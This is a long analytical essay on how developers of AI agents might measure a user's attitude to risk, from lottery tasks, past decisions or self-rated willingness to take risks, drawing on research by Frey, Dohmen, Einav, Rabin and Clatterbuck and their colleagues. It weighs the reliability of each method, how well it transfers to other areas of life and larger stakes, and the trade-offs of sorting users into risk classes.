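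*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used a wider set of measures from the same 1,507 people, including 22 propensity measures, eight frequency measures and nine behavioural measures. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all of them. The average correlation was 0.20 between propensity measures, 0.08 between behavioural measures, and 0.06 between propensity and behavioural measures. When Frey and colleagues averaged each person's rank across the behavioural measures, the result looked almost the same as if the ranks were random.

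They then looked for a general attitude to risk, much as psychologists look for general intelligence in the results of many tests. They found one that was shared by the propensity and frequency measures, and people's scores on it six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. It explained little or nothing of how people behaved in the tasks. The lottery tasks shared a separate factor, which was less stable over time.

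Behavioural measures had higher retest correlations over six months than in the panel data, averaging 0.46, compared with 0.68 for propensity measures. Young adults spending a day in a laboratory may well take more care than people answering a household survey. But even if we treat 0.46 as the reliability, using raw scores would give a mean squared error of 1.17, which is worse than using the population average.

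Studies have also compared methods that a developer might use. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which the correlation between Holt and Laury's list and an ordered menu of lotteries was only 0.16 to 0.17. Another study used the list, a menu and a self-rating to sort people separately into risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking groups. Any two methods put only 55–56% of people in the same group. That may be no better than chance, because even unrelated tests will often agree if both put most people in the same group. For example, if two unrelated tests each class 76% of people as risk averse and the rest as risk seeking, they will agree on about 64% of people.

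### How much of the disagreement is measurement error?

Two noisy measures can have a low correlation even if they measure exactly the same thing. The standard correction, which Zhu and colleagues give, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation cannot be expected to exceed 0.25 however well they measure the same attitude. Applying the formula to the averages from both projects, with Frey and colleagues' retest correlations standing in for reliability, gives these rough figures:

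| Pair of measures | Bagaïni and colleagues, observed | Corrected | Frey and colleagues, observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Two propensity | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| One of each | 0.1 at most | 0.26 at most | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Noise could account for most of the disagreement between behavioural tasks in the panel data, but not in Frey and colleagues' data. The most likely reason is that their tasks were more varied, including balloons, cards and a test of reactions to traffic. If we correct only the three lottery tasks in the same way, their correlations rise from 0.21–0.34 to about 0.46–0.74. I would not put much weight on the exact values, because they combine averages from different sets of measures, and two tasks done in the same sitting can share a source of error, such as a bad mood. But lottery questions probably have more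 in common than the raw correlations suggest.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, make a more careful version of this argument, using data from repeated surveys of California Institute of Technology students with real payments. Their method needs two versions of each measure, such as two similar price lists. Accidental slips on one list should be unrelated to slips on the other, so whatever the two scores share can be treated as attitude. This correction substantially increased the correlations between different ways of measuring risk attitude. The method assumes that errors on the two versions are unrelated, but a student who misunderstands one price list may misunderstand the other in the same way.

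To test whether measures disagree because they are noisy, Bagaïni and colleagues checked whether pairs of more reliable measures agreed better. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether two measures shared a domain explained 11.2%, and whether they shared a category explained 7.5%. They conclude that poor reliability is not the main reason for the disagreement.

That seems right for risk measures as a whole, but it is less informative about lotteries. Most of the 358 measures were self-reports, and many pairs covered quite different things, such as smoking and investment. If two attitudes are nearly unrelated, measuring them more precisely will not produce a correlation. Reliability could therefore explain very little across all the pairs and still matter a lot for two lottery tasks. But no plausible correction removes the gap between lotteries and self-reports,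 which remained when Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation separately.

Correcting a correlation shows researchers how closely two attitudes are related across a population, but it doesn't help any particular user's agent. Kate's agent, for example, can't use it to identify which of her answers were slips.

To reduce the error for Kate herself, the developer has to ask more questions. If the errors in repeated tasks are independent, making a task k times as long changes its reliability from ρ to

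kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a lottery task has a retest reliability of 0.25, doubling its length would raise that to 0.40, and making it five times as long would raise it to 0.63, about the same as a single propensity question. To reach 0.8, which Zhu and colleagues give as the conventional standard for a retest, the task would have to be twelve times as long, or 120 choices for a ten-row price list.

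Even this may be optimistic. Users get tired, and asking more questions on the same day does not average out the effect of that day's mood. Frey and colleagues found that combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not make the results much more stable over six months. It might be better to spread a few questions over the agent's first weeks, or to select them adaptively, as DOSE does.

A group's average attitude to risk is much easier to measure than one person's. Zhu and colleagues note that random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, so a measure can give a stable average for a group even if it is unreliable for each member. Lottery data could therefore help set an agent's starting point, which is also the average towards which the developer would shrink each user's score.

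### Caution, or trouble with the arithmetic?

Shrinkage only reduces errors that average out. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) argues that many errors in lottery choices don't average out, because people find lotteries hard to value and misjudge their value in predictable directions.

The experiment used sets of 100 boxes. In one example, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, she gets the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at more or less than $22.50 has made a mistake.

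Participants priced both versions using lists of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. With the lotteries, they undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses, as prospect theory describes. They made the same errors with the mirrors, to roughly the same extent. Those who showed the pattern most strongly for lotteries also tended to show it most strongly for mirrors. Oprea also found something like loss aversion in mirrors that could not produce a loss. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour reflects the difficulty of the task and should not count as a preference about risk.

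If so, an agent that copied a user's lottery choices would also copy her arithmetic mistakes. Suppose Kate values the lottery with 90 full boxes at $18. Her agent should respect the missing $4.50 if it reflects caution. But if she also values the mirror at $18, there is no reason to think she minds the risk, and she would probably want the agent to do the sum correctly. Using the population average instead would not solve the problem, because it would contain the same bias.

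Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected that the participants may have been confused. Three quarters of them made at least one error in the training questions. Among the rest, the typical participant priced the mirrors correctly but still showed the prospect-theory pattern for lotteries. According to the research blog Data Colada, Oprea also does not explain exactly how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

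Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that this result depends on looking at the median, and that the average price of the mirrors still shows the pattern among participants who made no training errors. Both results are possible because more than half of these participants could have priced a mirror correctly while enough of the others erred in the same direction to move the average. For those who priced the mirrors correctly, the lottery prices are reasonable evidence of a real attitude to risk. But a developer can't assume that most users are like them, because people setting up a travel assistant will probably get less training than Oprea's participants, most of whom still made mistakes.

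A developer could include a mirror or two in the set-up questions and compare each user's prices. This would catch a user who completely misreads the task. It would be less useful for measuring exactly how cautious a user is, because the difference between two noisy prices contains the noise from both.

Researchers also have no agreed way to decide which choices are mistakes. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in experiments on risky choice. They looked for specific misunderstandings, asked people how confident they were in their choices, and checked, as Oprea had, whether the same patterns appeared in a related task where they were clearly wrong. The methods identified different choices as mistakes and had conflicting implications for people's legitimate preferences about risk. An agent that corrects its user's apparent mistakes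 could therefore end up more or less cautious depending on which method its developer used to find them.

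## Does an attitude measured with lotteries carry over to real decisions?

Suppose a developer has dealt with all these problems and knows how cautiously Kate chooses between lotteries. Her agent still has to choose her insurance, invest her pension and get her to the airport. If it relies on her lottery choices, it assumes that she is equally cautious in other areas of life, with much larger sums, and outside a questionnaire.

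### From one area of life to another

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, used a large German survey in which people rated their willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, finance, sport, health and their careers. The correlation between any two areas was about 0.5. A single component, a weighted sum of the ratings, captured about 60% of the variation. The second figure more or less follows from the first, because five ratings that all correlate at 0.5 always have a component that captures 60%. If the ratings were unrelated, the figure would be 20%.

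A correlation of 0.5 between people's ratings for driving and for finance means that one rating leaves three quarters of the variation in the other unexplained. Some of that variation is noise. If each rating has a reliability of 0.61, the average for self-ratings in Bagaïni and colleagues' data, correcting for noise raises the correlation to about 0.8. But people who answer several questions in a row on the same scale may favour the same part of it, which would also raise the correlation.

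People's actual choices agree less closely. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their pension contributions. The options for each kind of insurance differed only in how much financial risk they left with the employee. For pensions, Einav and colleagues looked at the share of contributions that went into the two safest funds. They then checked whether employees who took more risk than their colleagues in one choice also did so in the others. These are some of the correlations:

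| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.24 |
| Dental and long-term disability insurance | 0.17 |
| Pension and prescription drug insurance | 0.06 |
| Pension and long-term disability insurance | 0.03 |

The average was 0.27 for pairs of insurance choices and 0.04 for the pension paired with any insurance choice. Employees who expect to be ill might buy more of several kinds of insurance without being especially cautious, but allowing for predicted and actual claims reduced the overall average only from 0.19 to 0.16. An employee's other insurance choices also predicted an insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic facts did. An agent choosing Kate's dental insurance could therefore learn something from her health insurance.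 It would learn almost nothing about how to invest her pension, although the link was stronger among older, better-paid and more financially sophisticated employees.

These correlations concern people's rank, so they would not change if everyone were twice as cautious about health as about disability, but an agent needs to know the actual level of caution. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested whether the same level fitted each household's choices of deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) for car and home insurance. They rejected this hypothesis, and many households appeared more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. Einav and colleagues used a similar but less strict test, which let the general level of caution differ between the six choices as long as it shifted for everyone together. Even then,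 only about 30% of employees made choices that fitted a single attitude.

Both tests depend on a model of how people choose, so a test could fail because the model is wrong. The 2011 test assumed that households maximise expected utility and know their true chance of making a claim. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, instead assumed that each household's attitude was stable, allowed for several alternatives to expected utility, and worked out the range of attitudes that fitted the household's three deductible choices. A developer can likewise either let the attitude vary by area or use a more flexible model. Letting the attitude vary is probably safer, because the developer can ask Kate a few questions about each area without knowing which model is right.

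### From small bets to savings

Under expected utility theory, a person's choices over small sums should help predict her choices over large ones, since a single utility function for wealth should cover both. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this leads to absurd results, and *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) explains the theorem in plain terms. Suppose that somebody would refuse a coin toss that would lose her $100 or win her $110, however rich she is, which seems reasonable. If she maximises expected utility and extra money matters less to her the more she has, she must also refuse a coin toss that would lose her $1,000 or win her any sum, however large.

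To see why, let W be her current wealth, and let V be the utility she would lose if she lost $100:

V = U(W) − U(W − 100)

She refuses the bet, so winning $110 must add no more than V. Now suppose that she is already $110 richer. She would refuse the same bet again, so the next $110 must be worth no more to her than the last $100 she gained. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, the last $100 of the first $110 contains at most 100/110, or 10/11, of its utility. The second $110 therefore adds at most 10/11 of V, the third at most (10/11)² of V, and so on. Even an infinite gain adds no more than

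V × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11V.

Each further $100 she loses tends to lower her utility by more. Losing the first $100 lowers it by V, and losing the second lowers it by at least as much. She would still refuse the small bet if she were $200 poorer, so losing a third $100 must lower her utility by at least as much as gaining $110 from that point would raise it. That $110 would restore the second $100 and the bottom $10 of the first, which together are worth at least 1.1V. By the same reasoning, losing the fourth $100 lowers her utility by at least 1.2V, the fifth by 1.31V and the tenth by about 2.03V. Losing $1,000 therefore lowers it by at least 14.2V. No prize is worth more than 11V to her, so she must refuse the bet that risks $1,000.

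The theorem applies even if she refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. In one of Rabin's examples, a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. Above that level, Rabin assumes only that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. If she has $340,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

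Suppose Kate has $100,000 in savings and is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100. If her agent applies the usual utility function to her total savings, it needs a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 91 to fit this choice. It will then turn down any coin toss that could lose her more than about $770, however much she could win. Offered a fund with equal chances of gaining 20% or losing 10% over the year, it will invest only about $2,500 of her $100,000.

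A developer could also make the opposite mistake. Experimenters like Holt and Laury usually apply the function to a lottery's payoffs and ignore the rest of the person's money. If Kate values a coin toss between $100 and nothing at $25, this method gives a coefficient of 0.5. An agent that applied 0.5 to her total savings would put all $100,000 into the fund and, if it could borrow without interest, would borrow another $400,000 to invest. It would also value the original coin toss at within a cent of $50, even though the coefficient came from Kate valuing it at $25.

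### Ways to fit both kinds of choice

Many people refuse small bets and still invest in shares, so some part of the theory must be wrong. Rabin explains this behavior by *loss aversion*, the extra weight that prospect theory gives to losses. Without probability weighting, the common estimates for prospect theory predict choices that are cautious but not absurd. A user refuses to risk $100 to win $110 but will risk $1,000 if she can win more than about $2,500.

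A second explanation is that people underweight the chance of winning. Someone who treats a 50% chance of winning as less than 47.6% will refuse to risk $100 to win $110 at every level of wealth, even if every dollar is worth the same to her. If she squares the probability of winning, she will still risk $1,000 on a 50% chance of winning anything above $3,000. Buchak's theory can therefore also fit both kinds of choice.

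*Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) compared these explanations in an experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam. When offered an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, 88% refused. The researchers then measured how much each student underweighted probabilities and raised that student's chance of winning to compensate, to 63% on average. If underweighting explained the refusals, most students should now have accepted, but 74% still refused. The researchers also described the same final sums in two ways. When students could lose €10 they already had, 78% took the safe option, compared with 62% when they chose between a sure €10 and a chance of €21 or nothing.

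Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox. This seems too strong, since most students still chose the safe option when they could not lose anything, and the difference between the two descriptions was barely statistically significant. But expected utility over total wealth cannot explain any difference between the two descriptions. Some economists defend the theory by applying utility to income from each bet instead of total wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard that as another way to make outcomes depend on a reference point.

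Another possible defence is that nobody refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe a test of this by Cox and others, who asked 41 German students to choose between a sure sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. The sure sums ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and the students had a small chance of playing for real through an arrangement with a casino. Most preferred the sure sum every time.

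People also tend to consider each bet separately, which economists call *narrow framing*. Paul Samuelson had a colleague who refused a single coin toss to win $200 or lose $100 but would accept a hundred of them. A hundred tosses win $5,000 on average, with a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. An agent may take hundreds of small risks for the same user. If it applies her answer about a single bet to each one, it will give up thousands of dollars to avoid a risk that almost disappears when the bets are combined. Asking her about a year of bookings would be better than asking about one.

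None of these theories guarantees that caution about small sums predicts caution about large ones. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' choices of deductible with their choices of liability limit, the most that an insurer will pay if the customer harms someone else. When households were ranked by caution, their order stayed roughly the same if the stakes were similar, but not if the stakes were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. If users' ranking changes as the stakes rise, the developer cannot correct for it by applying the same formula to everyone's small-stakes answers. For a pension, the developer has to ask about pension-sized sums, which means asking hypothetical questions.

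### From the laboratory to real behaviour

The most direct test is to check whether people who choose cautiously in lotteries also choose cautiously in real life. Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) did this with 1,122 members of a representative Dutch panel in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*. Each person did one of four lottery tasks for money or rated their own willingness to take risks, both in general and in financial matters. Everyone then made three financial decisions in the experiment, about a portfolio, an insurance policy and a mortgage. The researchers also had survey data on their savings, risky investments, investment property, financial insurance, health insurance deductibles and self-employment.

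Most of the measures predicted the portfolio and mortgage decisions in the experiment, but only Holt and Laury's list predicted the insurance decision. Charness and colleagues also ran 36 regressions, one for each pairing of six measures with six real-life behaviours. None was significant even at the 10% level, although three or four would be expected to reach that level by chance alone.

With only 200 to 250 people per measure, the study would usually have missed a correlation much below 0.2. Noise makes this worse, because if a lottery task has a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 with behaviour will appear as only 0.15. Charness and colleagues therefore also pooled the lottery tasks, giving them 371 to 830 people for each behaviour. People whose lottery choices were one standard deviation riskier had about 0.04 standard deviations less in savings, and 0.03 less of their money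 in risky investments. The second effect is in the wrong direction, and neither is significant. Even doubled to allow for noise, the effects are too small to help much in setting up an agent.

Results from other studies are more mixed. Charness and colleagues review some that found Holt and Laury's list was related to smoking, heavy drinking and not wearing a seat belt. They also cite a study of farmers in which a lottery task predicted who bought fertiliser but not who grew cash crops. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that estimates from choice tasks correlated well with people's reports of their financial decisions, but hardly at all with their decisions in other important areas. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the German paper, found that a standard lottery measure did not predict every behaviour studied. The best predictor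 of a behaviour was usually a question about that area of life.

Lottery tasks may also measure the wrong feature of people's attitudes. Suppose Kate will have either $100 or $300 next month, with equal chances, and must accept a coin toss to win or lose $50 in one of those cases. If she would rather face it when she has $300, economists call her *prudent*. Prudence is one of several *higher-order risk preferences*, which concern how people handle one risk when they already face another. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, argue that survey questions about risk often predict real behaviour because they capture these preferences. The usual model has only one measure of attitude, r, which determines both the user's risk aversion and her prudence, so it cannot learn the two separately. A user who is unusually prudent for her level of risk aversion would get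 an agent that held too little in reserve.

Real decisions depend on more than a person's attitude to risk. Charness and colleagues point out that people also judge the risks for themselves, take professional advice, copy others and decide as a household. If Kate's husband insisted on the large insurance policy, her bold lottery choices may still reflect her own attitude accurately. The lack of a correlation is therefore evidence against using lotteries to predict what users do, but weaker evidence that lotteries mismeasure what users want.

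### Learning from what users have done

An agent could learn from the user's past decisions instead of lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel assistant could ask how early someone usually gets to the airport, how often she misses her flight, and how early she arrived for each of her last ten departures from Los Angeles. An investment agent could read the record from the user's trading app, which does not rely on her memory and may also show the prices of other shares she could have bought that day. Most importantly, past decisions had real consequences and are the same kind the agent will make, so the developer does not have to guess how an attitude to coin tosses applies to flights.

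But the attitude behind a decision is hard to see. Suppose a traveller who arrives one hour early has a 10% chance of missing her flight, and one who arrives two hours early has a 2% chance. Kate knows this and arrives two hours early because she hates the risk. Nate is risk neutral and thinks missing a flight is as bad as losing six hours. Arriving two hours early instead of one would save him only 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 hours on average, which is not worth the extra hour's wait. But if he wrongly believes that arriving one hour early carries a 30% chance of missing the flight, he expects to save 0.28 × 6 = 1.68 hours, so he also arrives two hours early and his record is identical to Kate's. An agent with accurate information about queues should let Nate leave later and keep Kate's schedule as it is.

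The number of missed flights does not help the agent much. A traveller with a 2% chance of missing each flight will catch ten in a row about 82% of the time, and one with a 10% chance will do so about 35% of the time. If both caught all ten, the agent could not confidently tell them apart.

The same problem affects insurance, because a person may buy a lot of it out of caution or because she expects to claim. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows that researchers can separate the two without claims data, using only choices from menus of insurance plans, if the menus vary enough. But researchers need to know what was on the menus, and most purchase records include only what the person bought.

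A trading app can list what was for sale but not what the user considered. If Kate buys a volatile fund when a safer one with the same average return is available, the agent might conclude that she likes risk, but she may never have heard of the safer fund. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a sophisticated system could infer a preference from a comparison the user never made.

The app may also see only a small part of a user's finances. If Nate keeps $5,000 in shares of one technology company and $95,000 in the bank, the app shows all his money in one company, but he can lose at most 5% of his savings. An agent that managed all his money and copied the pattern in the app would put the full $100,000 into that company, a risk he has never taken.

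Habit makes a record of someone's decisions look more informative than it is. Alcoa's employees contributed to their pensions every pay period, but only about a quarter of those in Einav and colleagues' sample changed how they invested their contributions during the year. A year of identical contributions may reflect one decision, perhaps made long ago, so the agent should not treat each contribution as new evidence. High reliability does not solve this problem. In Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis of self-reported risky behaviour, reports about smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for those about ethical risks. Smoking is addictive, so people can give very consistent answers about it whatever their current attitude to risk.

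For many decisions there is no record to learn from. A new investor has no trades, and most people retire only once. Where records exist, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend combining them with questions such as "How satisfied were you with that trade?" But a user who has just doubled her money may be satisfied with a risk that she would not want her agent to repeat. The agent could instead ask her, before the result is known, whether she is comfortable with the risk and whether she chose it on purpose.

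## Self-reported willingness to take risks, and sorting users into classes

The quickest way to learn a user's attitude to risk is to ask her. Clatterbuck and colleagues would use the *general risk question* from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. People say whether they are generally prepared to take risks or try to avoid them, on a scale from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks").

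In the 2004 survey that Dohmen and colleagues analysed, all but 72 of 22,019 people answered the question. The average answer was 4.4, the most common was 5, and about 7% chose 0. The question is easier to fit on a set-up screen than any lottery task, so it matters a good deal whether the answers predict anything.

### Checking the answers against paid choices

Dohmen and colleagues tested the question on a separate random sample of 450 German adults, whom interviewers visited at home. Participants answered the general risk question early in a long questionnaire. At least 20 minutes later, they made 20 choices between a sure amount, which rose from €0 to €190, and a coin toss for €300 or nothing. Each person had a one-in-seven chance of being paid for one of these choices.

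People who rated themselves one point higher wanted about €6 more before they took the sure amount over the lottery. (The published coefficient is 0.611, which fits the other results only if the unit is €10, the step between rows.) A straight line fitted to the data predicts that someone who answers 0 will switch at about €59 and someone who answers 10 at about €120. The relationship is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it was still about €4 per point after Dohmen and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income, health and many other traits.

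But switching points still varied a lot among people who gave the same answer, with a standard deviation of about €65 around the line. By my calculation, the general risk question explains only about 5% of the variation in switching points. A developer could use it to compare large groups, but would learn little from it about how a particular user would choose.

The survey also covered some risky behaviour. This table compares the general risk question with a question on the same scale about the relevant area of life. The increases are in percentage points, for people one standard deviation more willing to take risks, after allowing for characteristics such as age, gender, income and wealth:

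| Behaviour | Share of people | Increase, general question | Increase, question about that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns shares | 34.1% | 2.9 | 11.7 (finance) |
| Plays sport | 66.2% | 6.1 | 14.3 (sport and leisure) |
| Is self-employed | 8.4% | 2.4 | 3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29.4% | 3.7 | 6.0 (health) |

The general question predicted all four behaviours, but the specific questions predicted them better. For shares, the difference was fourfold. An investment agent should therefore ask about willingness to take financial risks, which takes no longer than asking the general question.

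These behaviours are also self-reported, although people are unlikely to be wrong about whether they smoke or run a business. Frey and Fischer (2025), in *Mapping the Ecology of Risk*, used a much wider set of decisions. They collected 4,380 risky choices from Swiss residents, reduced them to 100, and asked another 933 people how often they had faced each one and taken the risk. They found that risk preference carried over to these choices to "some degree", but they also relied on self-reports.

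Few studies have tested self-ratings against independent records of behaviour. Charness and colleagues' Dutch study, in which self-ratings failed to predict six behaviours, also relied on survey data for those behaviours. In the panels that Bagaïni and colleagues analysed, self-ratings agreed more closely with each other than with lottery choices, but some of that agreement may arise because people describe themselves consistently.

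### Why one broad question can be steadier than many precise ones

Self-ratings were also much more reliable than behavioural tasks in those panels. This seems odd, since a lottery task has many exact questions and the general risk question is a single vague one.

In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in two German surveys to answer the general risk question and then explain their answers. Most said they had thought about their own experiences and behaviour. They mentioned investments, relationships, traffic and careers most often, and usually described risks they had chosen to take, such as buying a home or moving.

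A self-rating can draw on years of decisions, whereas a lottery task measures what someone does in one sitting. Each remembered decision may be weak evidence, because luck and circumstances also affected it. Suppose a single decision has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of risk attitude. If the errors are independent, the formula for lengthening a test gives an average of 14 decisions a reliability of 0.61, the same as a typical self-rating. People probably don't calculate an average, but they may form an impression that works similarly.

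People also know things about their decisions that an observer does not. Arslan and colleagues point out that the same act could be a risk someone took willingly, an impulse she regretted at once, a last resort, or something her skills made easy. Kate knows whether she gets to the airport early because of the bus timetable or because she is afraid of missing her flight, but an agent with only her arrival times has to guess.

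To see how much of this information survives in writing, Arslan and colleagues had coders read the explanations and guess each person's answer. The guesses correlated at 0.27 with the real answers. The explanations therefore gave the coders some useful evidence, but people's self-ratings evidently depended on much more than they wrote down.

Optimism may help explain how willing people say they are to take risks. In *Willingness to Take Risk*, Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2018) gave the general risk question to 348 people in Bonn, mostly students, and asked whether they had been thinking of the good or the bad side of risk. The correlation between the two answers was 0.63. People who thought of the good side also tended to be more optimistic. Optimism was very stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between scores a week apart.

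Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt consider this a strength of the question, because optimism affects what people do and so helps predict it. It is less clearly a strength for an agent. If Nate calls himself a risk-taker because he expects things to turn out well, an agent with accurate odds should not copy his optimism. He might want much less risk if he knew the real chances. Even if his answer stays the same over time, it could reflect both his attitude to risk and his mistaken beliefs.

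### What does a 7 mean?

An agent can value any lottery over money for a user if it knows her coefficient of relative risk aversion, r. Her self-reported willingness to take risks, such as an answer of 7, is not enough to value a single lottery, because the scale has no unit. To convert the answer into r, a developer needs data from people who have both answered the question and chosen between lotteries, and the result depends on which lotteries were used.

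In the paid experiment, the straight line predicts a switch at about €96 for people who answer 6 and €102 for those who answer 7. For a coin toss between €300 and nothing, these imply an r of 0.39 and 0.36. Dohmen and colleagues made a different conversion from a hypothetical question about investing a €100,000 prize in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve. For someone with no other wealth, it gives

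r = 2.9 − 0.381 × answer,

which is 0.61 for a 6 and 0.23 for a 7. The two methods disagree even more about people who answer 0, with an r of 0.57 from the paid choices and 2.9 from the hypothetical one. Wealthier people get higher values of r from the second method, so even then there is no single r for a 7.

Two people can also use the numbers differently. A mountain guide who compares herself with other guides might answer 5, while an accountant who has just left a safe job might answer 8. Arslan and colleagues found that a substantial minority of people compared themselves with others, and that the examples people gave differed by age. Older people rarely mentioned careers or sport, but were more likely than younger people to mention traffic, health and safety. A developer could find out how users use the numbers by asking them to rate a few fictional people on the same scale, but this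 would take longer.

Memory creates other problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people forget details and remember surprising or unpleasant events more easily than ordinary ones. The explanations that Arslan and colleagues collected fit this pattern, with 116 mentioning surgery but only 15 mentioning drinking and 7 smoking. Risks that build up slowly seem to come to mind less often, including some that matter for a pension, such as keeping too much of it in cash. People also rarely mentioned risks they had avoided. Among those who described a codeable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and 2% one they had avoided.

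Some users will want to look brave or sensible, to themselves or to others. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that people may feel less need to impress an AI than an interviewer, but they leave the question open. Even a user who isn't trying to impress anyone can describe herself as she would like to be rather than as she is.

### Five classes of traveller

Clatterbuck and colleagues would sort users into five classes instead of converting the answer into r, and give each class an agent with a ready-made attitude to risk. Their example is how early to arrive for an international flight. The first three columns below are theirs. I have added invented chances of missing the flight to show what the arrival times imply.

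| Answer | Class | Hours early | Chance of missing the flight | How bad a missed flight must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 | 10% | – |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 | 2% | 12.5 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 | 0.5% | 67 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 | 0.2% | 333 hours |
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 | 0.1% | 2,000 hours |

The last column is the extra wait, compared with the row above, divided by the fall in the chance of missing the flight. For example, arriving three hours early instead of two adds an hour of waiting and lowers the chance by 1.5 percentage points. For a risk-neutral traveller, the extra hour is worthwhile only if missing the flight is at least as bad as waiting for 1/0.015, or about 67, hours.

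In the earlier airport example, Nate was risk neutral and thought that a missed flight was as bad as losing six hours. With these odds, he should arrive one hour early, which falls under extreme risk love in the table. If he answers 5 because he neither likes nor dislikes risk, his agent will get him there three hours early. The developer chose that number without learning it from Nate's answer, and so assumed something about how much he minds missing a flight.

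Clatterbuck and colleagues say that experts could grade the actions, or developers could grade them from data. One possibility is to rank actions by how much average payoff they give up for safety. Another is to have the most cautious agent plan for the worst 5% of outcomes. This would at least adjust to the airport, since the slowest 5% of queues are much longer at some airports than at others. But the developer would still have to decide which percentile to use for a user who answers 3.

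### The line between 6 and 7

Suppose Maya answers 6 and Leo answers 7. Maya's agent gets her to the airport three hours early, and Leo's gets him there two hours early. A user who answers 4 gets the same agent as Maya, even though Maya's answer is closer to Leo's than to 4.

Maya might also have answered differently on another day. Given the spread of answers in the German survey and a reliability of 0.61, the random error in an answer has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If her answers average 6 over many occasions and the errors follow a bell curve, she will answer 7 or more about 37% of the time, each time getting an agent at least an hour bolder.

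With eleven classes, one for each answer, the developer could space the arrival times half an hour apart. Maya and Leo would then differ by 30 minutes. Maya would get the class for a 6 only about a quarter of the time, but most of her other results would be nearby classes. But the developer would have to design and check eleven agents, and do the same for investments, insurance and everything else they handle.

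Fewer classes would take less work to build and would put fewer users near a boundary, but the agents on either side of each boundary would differ more. Suppose the developer had only two agents, a cautious one that arrived four hours early for users who answered 6 or below, and a bold one that arrived two hours early for everyone else. Maya and Leo would then be two hours apart, and Leo would get the same agent as someone who answered 10.

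Sorting noisy answers into coarse classes does not remove the noise, even though the classes are meant to avoid fitting it. A small error has no effect in the middle of a class, but near the edge it can move a user into a different class and change their arrival time by too much. The developer could instead move each answer towards the average, as with the lottery scores earlier, and let the arrival time vary smoothly. At half an hour per point, Maya's and Leo's arrival times would be about 18 minutes apart.

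The better case for classes is practical. A developer can test five agents thoroughly, describe them in plain words and make sure none is reckless. Users can see all five and switch if they dislike the one they got. The developer can also set limits with a smooth rule, but it is harder to show users what they are choosing.

### Adjusting within one area of life

The class is only a starting point in this scheme. Suppose Maya keeps choosing slightly riskier flights than her agent suggests. The agent should then take more risk with flights but not with investments. It could also ask her whether a layover was too long, too short or just right. If her behaviour is very different from her self-report, it could move her to another class. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs more research.

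The Alcoa data support separating pensions from insurance, but not health insurance from dental. The scheme is also somewhat inconsistent, because it starts by applying one general answer to both flights and investments, but doesn't let an agent apply what it learns about flights to investments.

Asking the question separately for each area would solve this, but the developer could not use the same boundaries for every area. In the German survey, the average answer was 4.4 for risk in general and 2.4 for financial matters. Under the airport scheme's boundaries, a typical person would be in the default class on the general question and a more cautious class on the financial one. The averages don't show whether people are really more careful with money or imagine larger risks when the question mentions it.

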